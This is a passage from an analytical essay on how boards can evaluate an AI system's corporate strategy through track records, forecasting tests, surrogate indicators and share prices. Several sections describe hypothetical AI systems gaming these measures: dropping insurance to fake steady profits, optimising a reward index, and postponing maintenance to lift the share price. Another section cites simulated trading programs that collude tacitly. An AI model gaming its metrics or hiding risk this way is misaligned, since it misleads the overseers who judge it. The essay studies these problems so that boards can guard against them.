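The t-statistic is easy to misread. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, calculates that a manager with no skill has a 17 percent chance of achieving a ratio of at least 1 after one year. This differs from the chance that a manager with such a record has no skill, which also depends on how common skill is. Suppose one manager in ten has a true ratio of 0.5 and the rest have no skill. After 16 years, 5 percent of all managers are skilled and have a t-statistic of at least 2, and 2 percent are unskilled and have one too. So nearly three in ten of the managers who reach that threshold have no skill. The more candidates a board looks through for a good record, the more unskilled managers with one it will find.

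The manufacturer's board has seen nine of twelve purchases succeed. A system that was right half the time would have a 7 percent chance of doing at least that well. But the $4 billion purchase makes money on average only if its chance of success is above two thirds, and a system that succeeded exactly two thirds of the time would have a 39 percent chance of getting nine or more out of twelve. If the system kept succeeding 75 percent of the time, the board would need a record of 128 purchases to distinguish its success rate from two thirds at a t-statistic of 2.

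Counting successes also ignores their size. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) notes that a few investments produce a disproportionate share of venture capital returns, so the best-performing investors may have done very well purely by chance. If the manufacturer's twelve earlier purchases cost between $50 million and $300 million each, together they cost less than this one, and a single failure could outweigh all nine successes.

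### Thousands of prices and four big decisions

Years matter in the formula only because each year brings more results. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold proposed what fund managers call the fundamental law of active management, which *Active Risk and Information Ratio* states as follows:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets a year)

The square root again appears because good and bad luck partly cancel, so a hundred bets multiply the expected gain by 100 but the luck by only 10. Morgan Stanley illustrates this with a casino whose skill per bet at roulette is 0.027. On one bet its ratio is 0.027 and it could easily lose, but over a million bets the ratio rises to 27 and losing is practically impossible.

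If every decision is a yes-or-no bet for equal stakes, skill per bet is roughly the share of decisions that are right minus the share that are wrong. A pricing system that is right 51 percent of the time has a skill of 0.02. If it makes 10,000 independent decisions a year, its ratio is 0.02 × 100 = 2, and it reaches a t of 2 in one year. An acquisition system that is right 60 percent of the time has a skill of 0.2, ten times as much. But if it makes four decisions a year, its ratio is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the board has to wait 25 years for a t of 2, so results can hardly validate it.

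This holds only if the bets are independent. *How many independent bets are there?* objects that fund managers often count separate bets as if they were independent, and asks whether someone who holds ten shares has ten bets. If every pair of N bets has a correlation of r, the bets contain only as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 pricing decisions are worth about 99 independent ones. The pricing system's ratio then drops to 0.2, and the wait rises from one year to about 100.

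A correlation of 0.01 is a modest assumption, because the manufacturer's prices all rest on the same demand forecast and will all look good in a boom. The board can remove much of this shared luck by letting the system price a randomly chosen half of the products while the old method prices the rest. A boom lifts both halves, so the difference between their results reflects the pricing, as long as customers don't switch from one half to the other. The board cannot run such an experiment on a single $4 billion purchase.

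Skill can also vary over time, which Grinold's formula leaves out. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes dividing average skill by the standard deviation of skill. If the pricing system's yearly skill averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the ratio is 0.5 even if it makes a million decisions a year, and the wait is again 16 years. An AI system's developer may also replace it with a new version every year. A 16-year record would then describe sixteen different systems, and the board would be relying on the seventeenth being similar.

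### Strategies committed before the first verdict

So far we have assumed that each result arrives as soon as the decision is made. When results are delayed, the number of decisions still awaiting results is the number made each year multiplied by the delay in years. If a strategy takes five years to pay off and the board adopts a new one each January, it has committed the company to five strategies before it learns anything about the first. If the first fails because of a flaw in how management chooses strategies, the other four probably have the same flaw, and they may be expensive to reverse.

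If a board approves four strategies a year and each takes five years to produce a result, twenty will be under way before the first result arrives. The acquisition system needed 25 years of decisions, which would take 30 years to judge, far longer than most directors serve. A cautious board could wait for each result before approving the next strategy, but it would then get only one result every five years.

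### When an early indicator can replace the outcome

The obvious way to shorten the lag is to measure an earlier outcome. Medical researchers call this a surrogate, and often use tumor size, for example, in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which surrogates can be used to estimate long-term effects correctly.

Their method uses two sets of data. In one, researchers know who received a treatment, such as a training course, and have everyone's early results. In the other, they have both early and late results but don't need to know who was treated. They use the second set to predict late outcomes from early results, and call the prediction the surrogate index. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the first set.

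This works under three conditions. Assignment to the treatment has to be as good as random, once the researchers adjust for what they know about people beforehand. The relationship between early and late results has to be the same in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Among people with the same early results and background, those who were treated must do no better or worse later than those who weren't. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this last condition, called surrogacy, in 1989. It fails if the treatment affects the late outcome in any way that the early indicators miss.

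Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They set aside Riverside's later results and predicted them using data from the program's sites in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with a standard error 35 percent smaller than if they had waited for the actual outcomes. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single program in which no trainee was trying to raise the surrogate index.

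The manufacturer's board might use cost savings in the third year to predict what a merger will be worth. Suppose that in past mergers every $100 million of yearly savings went with $500 million of value. The new merger saves $300 million, so the index predicts $1.5 billion. But if management found the last $100 million by cancelling research that would have earned more than it cost, the merger is worth less than $1 billion. Surrogacy fails because management, in looking for savings, cut research whose effect on value isn't reflected in the savings figure.

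Athey and colleagues describe the same problem in online advertising. With informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A company that judged a new advertisement by its clicks could choose clickbait, which gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. They recommend using several surrogates, such as clicks and time spent on the website, since a treatment is less likely to distort all of them. Using several surrogates helps less when an AI system is rewarded on the combined index and can search for the easiest way to raise it. The board might do better to leave a few indicators, such as resignations among the rival's engineers, out of the reward. If savings rise while those indicators worsen, the board has a reason to investigate.

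A board usually can't find out in time whether the conditions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that their main conditions, taken together, can't be tested with the two data sets the method uses. They could check the conditions in California only because they also had the late results. A board could run the same check on old mergers, but the managers of those mergers were probably not trying to score well on its index.

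A company's strategy is also ongoing, unlike a training course. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) notes that earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short-term treatments, and develops a method for treatments that continue. The manufacturer's management will keep making decisions about the rival for five years, and an indicator from the first year can't reflect management's decisions in the fourth.

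### How to fake a five-year record

All of this assumes the record is honest. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a fund manager with no skill can produce an excellent record without falsifying anything.

A manager can fake a track record by making a bet once a year that gains 10 percent with probability 10/11 and otherwise loses everything. On average the fund ends where it started, because 10/11 × 1.1 = 1. But the chance of winning five times in a row is (10/11)⁵, or 62 percent, so most managers who try this will have an unbroken five-year record of 10 percent gains.

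Such a bet is easy to construct. The manager of a $100 million fund sells 110 contracts, each of which pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 1-in-11 chance occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Ignoring interest, the contracts bring in $10 million at a fair price, so the fund holds exactly the $110 million it might owe. The fund gains 10 percent if the event doesn't occur and loses everything if it does.

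More modest records are easier to fake. The chance that a manager with no skill produces an unbroken record is:

| Yearly gain above the benchmark | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A high t-statistic doesn't rule out such a bet. The fund gains the same amount every year until the crash, so its measured volatility is zero and its t-statistic is infinite, although the bet's true volatility is 32 percent a year and its true information ratio is zero. More frequent reports don't help either, because the manager can split the yearly bet into daily ones with the same overall chance of survival.

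Foster and Young's theorem on fees assumes a benchmark that anyone can trade and that either is safe or has returns with a continuous probability distribution. It also assumes that the manager can sell fully covered options at a fair price, and that the contract never makes the manager pay for bad results. A manager with no skill can then produce any series of yearly returns relative to the benchmark, x₁ to x_T, with probability 1 / (x₁ × … × x_T), provided none of them is below 1 (a value of 1.1 means 10 percent above the benchmark). The ratio of this manager's expected fees to the fund's expected final value before fees is at least as high as it is for a manager who produces the same series with certainty. The unskilled manager may still earn less in dollars, since the fund often crashes.

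Paying the manager only at the end, or requiring the manager to own part of the fund, reduces the gain from faking but does not remove it. Penalties do not solve the problem either, because any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk also keeps out skilled ones. Suppose both kinds of manager must put down a deposit D, which they lose if the fund crashes, and earn a fee F for five years of 10 percent gains. The unskilled manager earns F with probability 0.62 and loses D with probability 0.38, so the contract is worth taking if F is more than 0.61 × D. The skilled manager never crashes, but could have invested the deposit privately and earned 61 percent on it over the five years, and so also wants a fee of more than 0.61 × D.

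The journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on their history of returns alone. Managers can still game schemes that postpone bonuses or claw them back, unless investors can also see the fund's positions and strategies. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that contracts can remove a manager's incentive to hide tail risk. But a contract that stops skilled managers from gambling doesn't necessarily keep out unskilled ones.

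The argument about penalties is weaker for a company than for a fund. A good fund manager can use the same skill on private savings, but the vendor of the manufacturer's AI system can't use its deposit to run a manufacturer. If the deposit would earn only the ordinary return elsewhere, a skilled vendor would accept any positive fee, while an unskilled one would still need a fee of at least 0.61 × D. A fee between zero and 0.61 × D would therefore attract only the skilled vendor. This works only if the vendor puts up a large deposit and the board holds it long enough for a hidden risk to emerge.

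This kind of faking carries over easily to corporate management, which can take hidden risks without selling options. Suppose the manufacturer pays $20 million a year to insure against a 2 percent yearly chance of losing a factory worth $1 billion. A system that cancels the insurance raises profit by $20 million a year and has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without a loss. The system need not intend to deceive anyone. If a developer tries many systems and keeps those with the steadiest profits, some of the ones it keeps will have dropped the insurance.

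A board can defend itself without following the whole strategy by limiting how much the strategy can lose. If the most it can lose in a year is 10 percent, a fair bet that gains 10 percent succeeds only half the time, and the chance of an unbroken five-year record falls from 62 percent to 3 percent. Auditors or risk managers have to verify the limit by examining contracts, debts and insurance policies, which they know how to do. This could work well for the manufacturer's pricing decisions, but not for the $4 billion purchase, which the company can't make without risking a large loss.

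### Passing a forecasting test without knowing anything

Instead of looking at profits, the directors could ask the system to state the probability of success before each purchase, and later compare these forecasts with what happened. Economists have found that somebody who knows nothing about the subject can pass most such tests.

The simplest test compares the average forecast with the share of purchases that succeeded. An ignorant forecaster can pass it by forecasting 100 percent when past forecasts have been too low on average, 0 percent when they have been too high, and 50 percent when they have been exactly right. The gap between the average forecast and the success rate then shrinks toward zero as forecasts accumulate, whatever the outcomes.

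Those forecasts would look absurd, so a board might use a stricter test called calibration. About 70 percent of the purchases that the system gave a 70 percent chance should succeed, and likewise for every other percentage. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass this test too, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the finding to every test that has a fixed deadline and that a true expert would reliably pass.

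*Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) considers tests with no deadline. Each test must have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. It must also be "future-independent", meaning that a verdict can use only the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way. For any such test and any δ > 0, there is a random method of forecasting that passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ on every possible sequence of outcomes. If a test passes true experts 95 percent of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass almost 95 percent of the time, even if the board collects data forever. Shmaya (2008) proved a related result for testers with infinitely long records.

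The proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and nature, in which nature picks the outcomes and the forecaster wins by passing the test. If the forecaster knew the probabilities nature was using, he could announce them and win with probability at least 1 − ε. Under certain technical conditions, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a player who can do this well against any known random strategy also has a single random strategy that does almost as well against all of them. Most of the work in the paper is showing that those conditions hold.

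Heavier penalties don't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if an informed expert would accept a contract that punishes failure on a future-independent test, an uninformed expert would too, even if they judge the contract by its worst case.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the test, or at least the odds that the tester will choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single forecasting method passes every test, so a board could gain something by keeping its test secret. Secrecy is hard to maintain in practice, because bonus terms are written down and an AI system's developer can learn about the test from which systems boards have kept or dropped.

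A board can more easily relax the assumption that the test must pass an honest expert whatever the true probabilities are. A forecaster who gives every purchase a 50 percent chance of success might be telling the truth, but doesn't help the board choose between them, so the board loses little by rejecting that forecaster. The theorem does not extend to cases in which the true probabilities always stay outside some middle band, such as 40 to 60 percent. A board could therefore insist on confident forecasts, though it would sometimes dismiss an honest expert because the true odds were about even.

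### Full theories, hard computations and rival experts

In 2006, Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg devised a test to which the theorem doesn't apply. The forecaster must submit a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. The tester can then reject the theory partly for what it predicts in situations that haven't happened yet, which a future-independent test can't do. Dekel and Feinberg's proof relied on the continuum hypothesis, a disputed assumption about infinite sets. Olszewski and Sandroni didn't need that assumption to construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass (*A nonmanipulable test*, 2009).

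No human chief executive could write down a forecast for every possible future, but an AI system comes much closer. If the company keeps a frozen copy, the board can ask it thousands of questions in advance, such as what would happen to the merger if the rival's two largest customers left or if interest rates doubled. But Sandroni's 2003 result applies to every test with a fixed deadline, including tests of complete theories, so Dekel and Feinberg's guarantee is of little use to directors who have to decide within five years. The board could still find contradictions in the answers, or forecasts that past mergers have already shown to be wrong.

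In a 2009 paper, Lance Fortnow and Vohra looked instead at how much computation it takes to cheat. They constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only by solving problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. That limit applies to AI systems as well as people. But the test was designed around a hard computation, and nobody has shown that forecasts of mergers or sales would be similarly hard to fake.

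The most practical reply is to test two forecasters against each other. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison will identify that expert within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are nearly as good. The tester checks which expert gave the higher probability to what actually happened, so neither has to forecast situations that never arise. Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a related test in the same year. The tester groups occasions by what one expert forecast and checks whether the other is still calibrated within each group, then does the same with the experts swapped. An informed expert passes whatever the rival does, while an ignorant one fails in all but a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

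A board could apply this by buying forecasts from a second AI system and recording both sets before each decision. Directors would then compare the forecasts with the outcomes, so they wouldn't have to follow an argument between the systems, as they would in an AI debate. Suppose the manufacturer's system had given each of its twelve purchases an 80 percent chance of success, and a rival system had given each 50 percent. Every success multiplies the odds in favor of the first system by 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5), and every failure multiplies them by 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5). If the board started with no preference and one of the systems is informed, then after nine successes and three failures the odds are 4.4 to 1 that it is the first.

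That last condition is the hardest for a board to check. If neither system gives the true probabilities, comparing them only shows which was less wrong. Two systems trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, and when their forecasts agree, the board learns nothing from comparing them.

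## Market evidence: what share prices tell a board about a strategy

The share price already gives the board of a listed company a free forecast from outsiders with money at stake. Investors who expect a strategy to fail sell the shares and those who expect it to succeed buy them, so the price is roughly an average of their views, weighted by how much they trade. If the manufacturer's directors can't follow the AI system's analysis, perhaps they can rely on investors to assess it.

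### Gordon's case for the share price

*The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005* (Gordon, 2007) argues that American boards have done something like this for decades. About 20 percent of the directors of large public companies were independent of management around 1950, and about 75 percent were by 2005. Independent directors know less about the business than insiders do, so the change looks odd if a board's job is to understand the company.

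Gordon argues that directors need both information about the company and independence from its managers to monitor them. In a private company, which has no share price, independent directors have little information, and insiders may be the better monitors despite their conflicts of interest. Once the shares trade among well-informed investors, the price and analysts' reports give independent directors much of the information they lacked. This shrinks the insiders' advantage, so independence becomes more valuable than the insiders' extra knowledge.

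Gordon gives several reasons to think that prices did become more informative. In a sample of large companies, the average annual filing with the securities regulator grew from 16 pages in 1951 to 166 in 2004. Institutions such as pension and mutual funds, which can afford research, owned 9 percent of American shares by value in 1950 and 68 percent in 2004. Individual share prices also moved less in step with the market, which Gordon takes as a sign that traders were responding to news about particular companies. Meanwhile, confidence in managers' own information fell. The conglomerates of the 1960s rested on the belief that a head office could allocate money among unrelated businesses better than investors could. Several failed in the 1970s, and in the 1980s buyers took over many others and broke them up.

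This is probably the best existing argument for judging by results, because it describes boards that gave up inside knowledge for a reason. But Gordon does not think directors can leave strategy to the market. He wants the independent board to decide when the market has misvalued the company or its strategy, and directors who can't follow the strategy are badly placed to do that. He also acknowledges that researchers have searched for a sizable link between board independence and company performance without finding one. He answers that independent boards improve the whole economy, for instance by making companies' disclosures more reliable, and that comparing one company with another would miss this. That may be true, but it makes the benefit hard to test.

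### Do informative prices go with independent boards?

Gordon predicts that, other things equal, companies with more informative share prices should have more independent directors. Ferreira, Ferreira and Raposo (2011), in *Board structure and price informativeness*, found the opposite in data on 1,443 non-financial American companies from 1990 to 2001. Their main measure of informativeness was the probability that a trade comes from somebody with private information, estimated from how often buying and selling depart sharply from their normal pattern.

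In the fifth of companies with the least informed trading, about 80 percent of directors were independent, against about 70 percent in the fifth with the most, a difference of one seat on a board of ten. Part of the gap comes from other differences between the companies, such as size. After accounting for those, the researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in informed trading went with a drop of about 2 percentage points in the share of independent directors. When they compared each company only with itself in other years, the estimate shrank to roughly a third of that. Two other measures of informativeness also went with fewer independent directors.

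They conclude that an informative share price substitutes for some of the board's oversight. If the price falls after a bad decision, the company becomes cheaper to take over, and a buyer can dismiss the management even if the directors won't. The pattern was indeed stronger among companies with few takeover defenses.

Their model also shows when Gordon would be right. Let t be the chance that a buyer removes a bad chief executive whom the share price has exposed but the board has kept. Let b be the chance that the board discovers a bad chief executive when the price reveals nothing. More informative prices make independent directors more valuable if 1 − t − b is positive and less valuable if it is negative. If t is 0.3, the result is −0.2 for a board that nearly always discovers the problem itself (b = 0.9) and 0.6 for one that rarely does (b = 0.1). The manufacturer's board is close to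 the second case, so it has more to gain from an informative price than most boards in the study, provided the price does expose bad management. The data offer only weak support for this. The negative relation was weaker in companies that spend heavily on research, which outsiders presumably find harder to understand, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers tested all the influences together.

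Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas asked in 2010 whether outside directors improve performance. New American rules in the early 2000s had forced some companies to add outsiders, while others already had enough. This let the researchers largely avoid the problem that companies choose boards to suit themselves. Performance improved after outsiders joined if information about the company was easy to get, and worsened if it was hard to get. If directors could judge a strategy by its results without understanding it, the difficulty of getting information should have mattered much less.

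However, the researchers measured how hard it was to get information about a company by things like how many analysts followed it and how much their forecasts disagreed. Where analysts struggle, the share price is probably less informative too, so these outsiders may have lacked a good measure of performance as well as an understanding of the business. The study can't separate the two problems. The manufacturer's directors could easily have both, since analysts would find its strategy as hard to follow as they do.

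### The market's reaction to an acquisition

The usual yardstick for a single deal is the announcement return, which is how much the buyer's shares move in the few days around the announcement, beyond what the whole market's movement would explain. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020) looked at articles in three leading finance journals that measured the value created by acquisitions, and found that 92 percent had used this yardstick. They then tested it on more than 47,000 acquisitions that American companies announced between 1980 and 2018. They published the final version in the *Journal of Finance* in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author.

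They compared announcement returns with several later outcomes, including whether the buyer wrote down the deal's goodwill within five years, whether its return on assets improved relative to its past and its industry, and whether the deal was completed. Goodwill is the part of the purchase price that exceeds the fair value of the target's identifiable assets, so a buyer that takes a large write-down comes close to admitting that it paid too much. About 15 percent of the deals they could trace had a goodwill write-down, which averaged 57 percent of the purchase price.

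The correlations between these outcomes and announcement returns over three or eleven days ranged from −0.01 to 0.02. A correlation near 1 would be unrealistic, because any measure of how a merger turned out is noisy and managers have some discretion over write-downs. But write-downs and returns on assets had correlations of about 0.13 with each other, so they seem to reflect something real that announcement returns don't.

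A simple model could also partly predict the outcomes from facts known on the day, such as the relative size of the deal, whether the buyer paid in cash or shares, whether the target was listed, and the buyer's size, debts and recent share returns. Over five years, the shares of buyers in the model's top 30 percent of deals beat those in the bottom 30 percent by 8 to 11 percent. Ranking the same deals by announcement return gave a difference of less than 3 percent.

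The gap between the model and the market reaction may be partly because an announcement return should reflect only news. Investors already knew the buyer's debts and past returns, so a well-functioning market would have priced in their implications before the announcement. But the model could still predict share returns over the following five years, which it couldn't have done if prices had already included everything it used.

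### Why the reaction says so little about the deal

In a summary for directors, *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation* (2026), Ben-David illustrates the problem with two purchases by Microsoft. When Microsoft announced the $68 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in 2022, its shares rose 2.42 percent, or about $55 billion. Two years earlier, it had bought CyberX, a small company, for $160 million, and its shares rose 2.25 percent, or $33.5 billion. The rise in 2020 is much more likely to reflect a change in investors' view of Microsoft than a belief that CyberX was worth more than 200 times what Microsoft paid.

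When a company announces an acquisition, investors learn something about why it is buying, such as a failed research project or a new competitor. The buyer is usually much larger than the target, so even a small revision to the buyer's own value outweighs any news about the deal. Of Cisco's 140 acquisitions, 91 percent had an implied gain or loss larger than the price of the deal. Across the whole sample, the dollar size of the reaction was 6 to 13 times more closely tied to the size of the buyer than to the size of the deal.

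The manufacturer's purchase is worth 40 percent of the company, so news about the deal should account for more of the share price reaction than it did for CyberX, but the reaction would still be hard to interpret. The deal gains $500 million if it works and loses $1 billion if it doesn't. With a 75 percent chance of success, it gains $125 million on average, which would raise the share price by 1.25 percent. With a 60 percent chance, it loses $100 million on average, which would lower the price by 1 percent. To tell these two cases apart, the directors have to detect a difference of 2.25 percentage points.

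Three-day announcement returns in the study had a standard deviation of 6.6 percent. If the manufacturer's share price has that much normally distributed noise unrelated to the deal, a board that approves the deal whenever the reaction is above the midpoint between the two cases will be right 57 percent of the time. This assumes investors know the exact chance of success. The shares of a $10 billion company are probably steadier than the average in the sample, but halving the noise raises the figure to only 63 percent.

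In a 2018 paper, *Can Deal Failure Be Predicted*, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen found that announcement returns had moderate power to forecast write-downs, and more for large deals and listed targets. The manufacturer's deal is large and its target is listed. But in their later and much larger study, Ben-David and colleagues searched many combinations of deal types and found none in which announcement returns reliably predicted outcomes.

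The same study gives no support to treating the market's reaction as advice and dropping a deal if the price falls. Completing the deals that investors welcomed and withdrawing the ones they disliked was associated with five-year returns about 5 percent lower than doing the reverse, though this isn't a clean experiment because companies don't withdraw deals at random. Following the simple model instead was associated with a gain of more than 20 percent.

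A crude check on the reasoning may therefore be more useful to a board than the market's reaction. Ellahie, Hshieh and Zhang propose one in *Measuring the Quality of Mergers and Acquisitions* (2025). They calculate how much the target's return on equity (its profit divided by the shareholders' money on its books) would have to improve for the buyer to break even on the price. Over the first three years, growth in the buyer's own return on equity was 11 percentage points lower when the deal needed a large improvement than when it needed a small one.

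In a simplified version for the manufacturer, the rival has $2 billion of equity and earns $200 million a year, a return of 10 percent. If the manufacturer's shareholders expect 8 percent a year on the $4 billion purchase price, and profits don't grow after the merger, the rival has to earn $320 million a year, a return of 16 percent. Directors who can't follow thousands of assumptions about customers and costs can still ask whether any company in the industry has ever earned 16 percent.

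### Dismissals and long winning streaks

Boards also judge chief executives on years of performance. According to economic theory, they should first filter out industry-wide luck. Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan tested whether they do, using 3,365 departures of American chief executives between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, boards in that industry became twice as likely to dismiss their chief executives. Poor performance across the stock market had a similar but smaller effect.

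Boards may have better reasons for this than it seems. A recession can expose weaknesses that a boom hides, and a shrinking industry may need a different kind of manager. But a board that can't assess the strategy can't tell whether bad results in a recession come from a weakness in the strategy or from the recession itself. The manufacturer's directors could replace a good system in a slump and keep a poor one through a boom.

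In later work, Jenter and Katharina Lewellen estimated that between 38 and 55 percent of chief executive departures would not have happened if performance had been good. That is far more than earlier studies had classed as dismissals, so boards already rely a good deal on results. Boards also seem to learn slowly how able a chief executive is, and to act as if ability could change from year to year. That assumption would be correct for an AI system that its developer keeps updating.

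Boards tend to dismiss chief executives over results that arrive late. Ben-David and colleagues found that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs around a goodwill write-down than after a bad announcement return. That seems sensible, because announcement returns predict little, but most of the write-downs they traced came in the third year after the deal or later.

A long run of superior results is better evidence than a short one, but some companies will have long runs by luck. In 2012, Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed worked out how many to expect, using data on American companies from 1965 to 2008. A company that does well one year tends to do well the next, so they could not treat each year's results as independent. They instead measured how often companies in general move from one performance rank to another, and calculated how many long runs would occur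 if every company faced those same odds.

Persistence greatly affects how many companies have long runs of high performance. If each of 5,000 companies had a one-in-five chance of being in the top fifth each year, regardless of its past, almost certainly none would be there ten years in a row. If a company in the top fifth has a 60 percent chance of staying there for another year, about ten companies will have such a run (5,000 × 0.2 × 0.6⁹), even though none is better managed than the rest.

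Henderson and his colleagues found considerably more long runs of superior performance than their model produced, so lasting superiority does exist, and boards can in principle judge strategies by results. But a board looking at one company needs to see a very long run to rule out luck, for the same reasons that it takes decades to identify a skilled fund manager.

### When investors can't follow the strategy either

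A share price can reflect only information that investors have. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that it can't reflect even all of that if the information is costly to obtain. If it did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it, and the price would have no information to reflect. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by enough for investors to recover the cost of their research.

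Prices are therefore less informative where research is more expensive. Suppose an investment fund can analyze an ordinary merger for $2 million. Funds will keep analyzing such mergers until the remaining mispricing is worth less than about $2 million to the next fund. If it costs $50 million to work out what the manufacturer's system is doing, funds will leave much larger errors in the price.

*The Effects of Information Acquisition on Mergers and Acquisitions* (Wang, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, reports evidence that fits this. Wang measured investors' research into a merger by web traffic to the companies' filings on the American regulator's public database. When there was more traffic, the market's short-term reaction better predicted the merger's later gains. The same was true of traffic to the filings of competitors, suppliers and customers. This qualifies the finding that announcement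 returns are useless, but it doesn't help the manufacturer, because investors can't learn from its filings why the system chose this rival at this price.

Directors can still learn from the share price, because it reflects the views of investors, who may know more than management about a competitor's plans or the demand for a product. The price leaves out information that only the company has, such as the system's internal forecasts and its performance in tests. A board needs that information to check the system, and it is in a better position than any investor to demand it.

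Investors have AI systems too, which may make their research easier. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news, and that other signs of informed trading fell too. They also found early evidence that share prices were more informative over the long run in companies whose investors relied more on such tools. If that continues, investors' systems might be able to follow the manufacturer's strategy when its directors can't, and the share price would then reflect analysis that the board can't get any other way.

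Share prices may mislead a board when software does the trading. In 2025, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated markets in which trading programs with private information learned by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively against each other, without communicating or being designed to do so, which kept their profits high and made prices less informative. Whether real trading systems behave this way is unclear. A more basic worry is that investors' systems may be built on the same few models as the manufacturer's. They would then tend to rate its strategy highly because of the same errors, and the share price would look like independent confirmation.

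### What happens when the board acts on the price

Even a well-informed price can become less useful once directors rely on it, a problem Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analyzed in 2010. Investors pay according to what they expect the company to be worth after the board responds, so the price includes their guess about the response.

Suppose investors know how good the manufacturer's strategy is, and the directors know only the share price. If the board does nothing, the company is worth $10 billion with a sound strategy, $8 billion with a mediocre one and $6 billion with a failing one. Replacing the system costs $1 billion. It recovers $3 billion if the strategy is failing, but only $500 million if it is mediocre. The board should therefore replace the system only if the strategy is failing.

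| Strategy | Worth if the board does nothing | Worth if it replaces the system |
|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | $8 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Failing | $6 billion | $8 billion |

If investors expect the board to make the right decision, they will value the company at $8 billion in both cases, because the board would soon drop a failing strategy. The directors therefore can't tell from the share price which case they are in.

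Suppose the directors decide never to act at $8 billion and to wait for $6 billion. If the price fell to $6 billion, they would replace the system, which would make the company worth $8 billion, so investors would not let the price fall that far. Suppose instead they decide always to act at $8 billion. A company with a mediocre strategy would then be worth only $7.5 billion, but at that price the directors would conclude that they shouldn't act, and the company would be worth $8 billion again. No rule based on the price alone is both sensible for the board and consistent with what investors expect.

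The directors can avoid this problem if they have some information of their own. If a reviewer can tell them whether the strategy is failing or merely mediocre, they can act correctly when the market values the company at $8 billion, and investors can go on pricing it as before. Bond and his colleagues describe the two kinds of information as complementary, meaning that a board learns more from the price if it already knows something itself. A board therefore cannot count on the price to make up for its own ignorance.

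Traders' research also depends on what they expect the company to do. In a 2023 study of acquisitions, Adra and Barbopoulos found that when a buyer's share price had not been very informative before the announcement, it became much more informative if the market reacted well. They attribute this to the deal becoming more likely to go through. That is plausible, since few people would pay to analyze a merger that will probably never happen. A board that promised to drop any deal the market disliked might therefore discourage the research it was counting on, at least for the doubtful deals where it needs that research most.

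### Raising the price at the company's expense

Management can respond to the board's use of the share price as well. Gordon, writing a few years after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, illustrates this with a company that has a million shares, earns $5 a share and trades at ten times its earnings, or $50. If it earns $6 the next year and investors decide that it is a faster-growing company worth fifteen times its earnings, the price rises to $90. A chief executive with options on 50,000 shares at $50 gains $2 million, although the company earned only $1 million more. The executive therefore has a strong reason to produce the extra dollar of earnings per share by whatever means are available.

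Gordon proposes that the board monitor the accounts as well as the share price. But management can sacrifice long-term value without breaking any accounting rule. Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 that it may do this even when investors know exactly what it is doing.

Suppose the manufacturer earns $500 million a year and investors value it at 20 times its profit, or $10 billion. Management can add $10 million to this year's profit by postponing maintenance, which will cost an extra $15 million next year. Investors can't see whether management has postponed maintenance, but they know it has a reason to. They therefore assume it has and subtract $10 million from whatever profit it reports. When management reports $510 million, investors correctly infer that the true figure is $500 million.

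If management stopped postponing the maintenance and reported the company's true earnings of $500 million, investors would still subtract $10 million and value the company as if it earned $490 million. Its shares would lose 2 percent of their value, or $200 million in total. So management postpones the maintenance every year, and each time the company loses $5 million without raising its share price.

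This happens only if management cares about the current share price as well as the company's long-run value. A board that keeps or replaces management based on the share price gives management a reason to care about it. The argument doesn't require greed, so it also applies to an AI system that a company has trained or selected to raise the share price, and such a system may find many more expenses to postpone than a human manager would. Unlike investors, directors can send an engineer to check the maintenance at the factories. If they publish the findings, investors would have no reason to subtract anything.

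## Company evidence: what happens to targets that boards set

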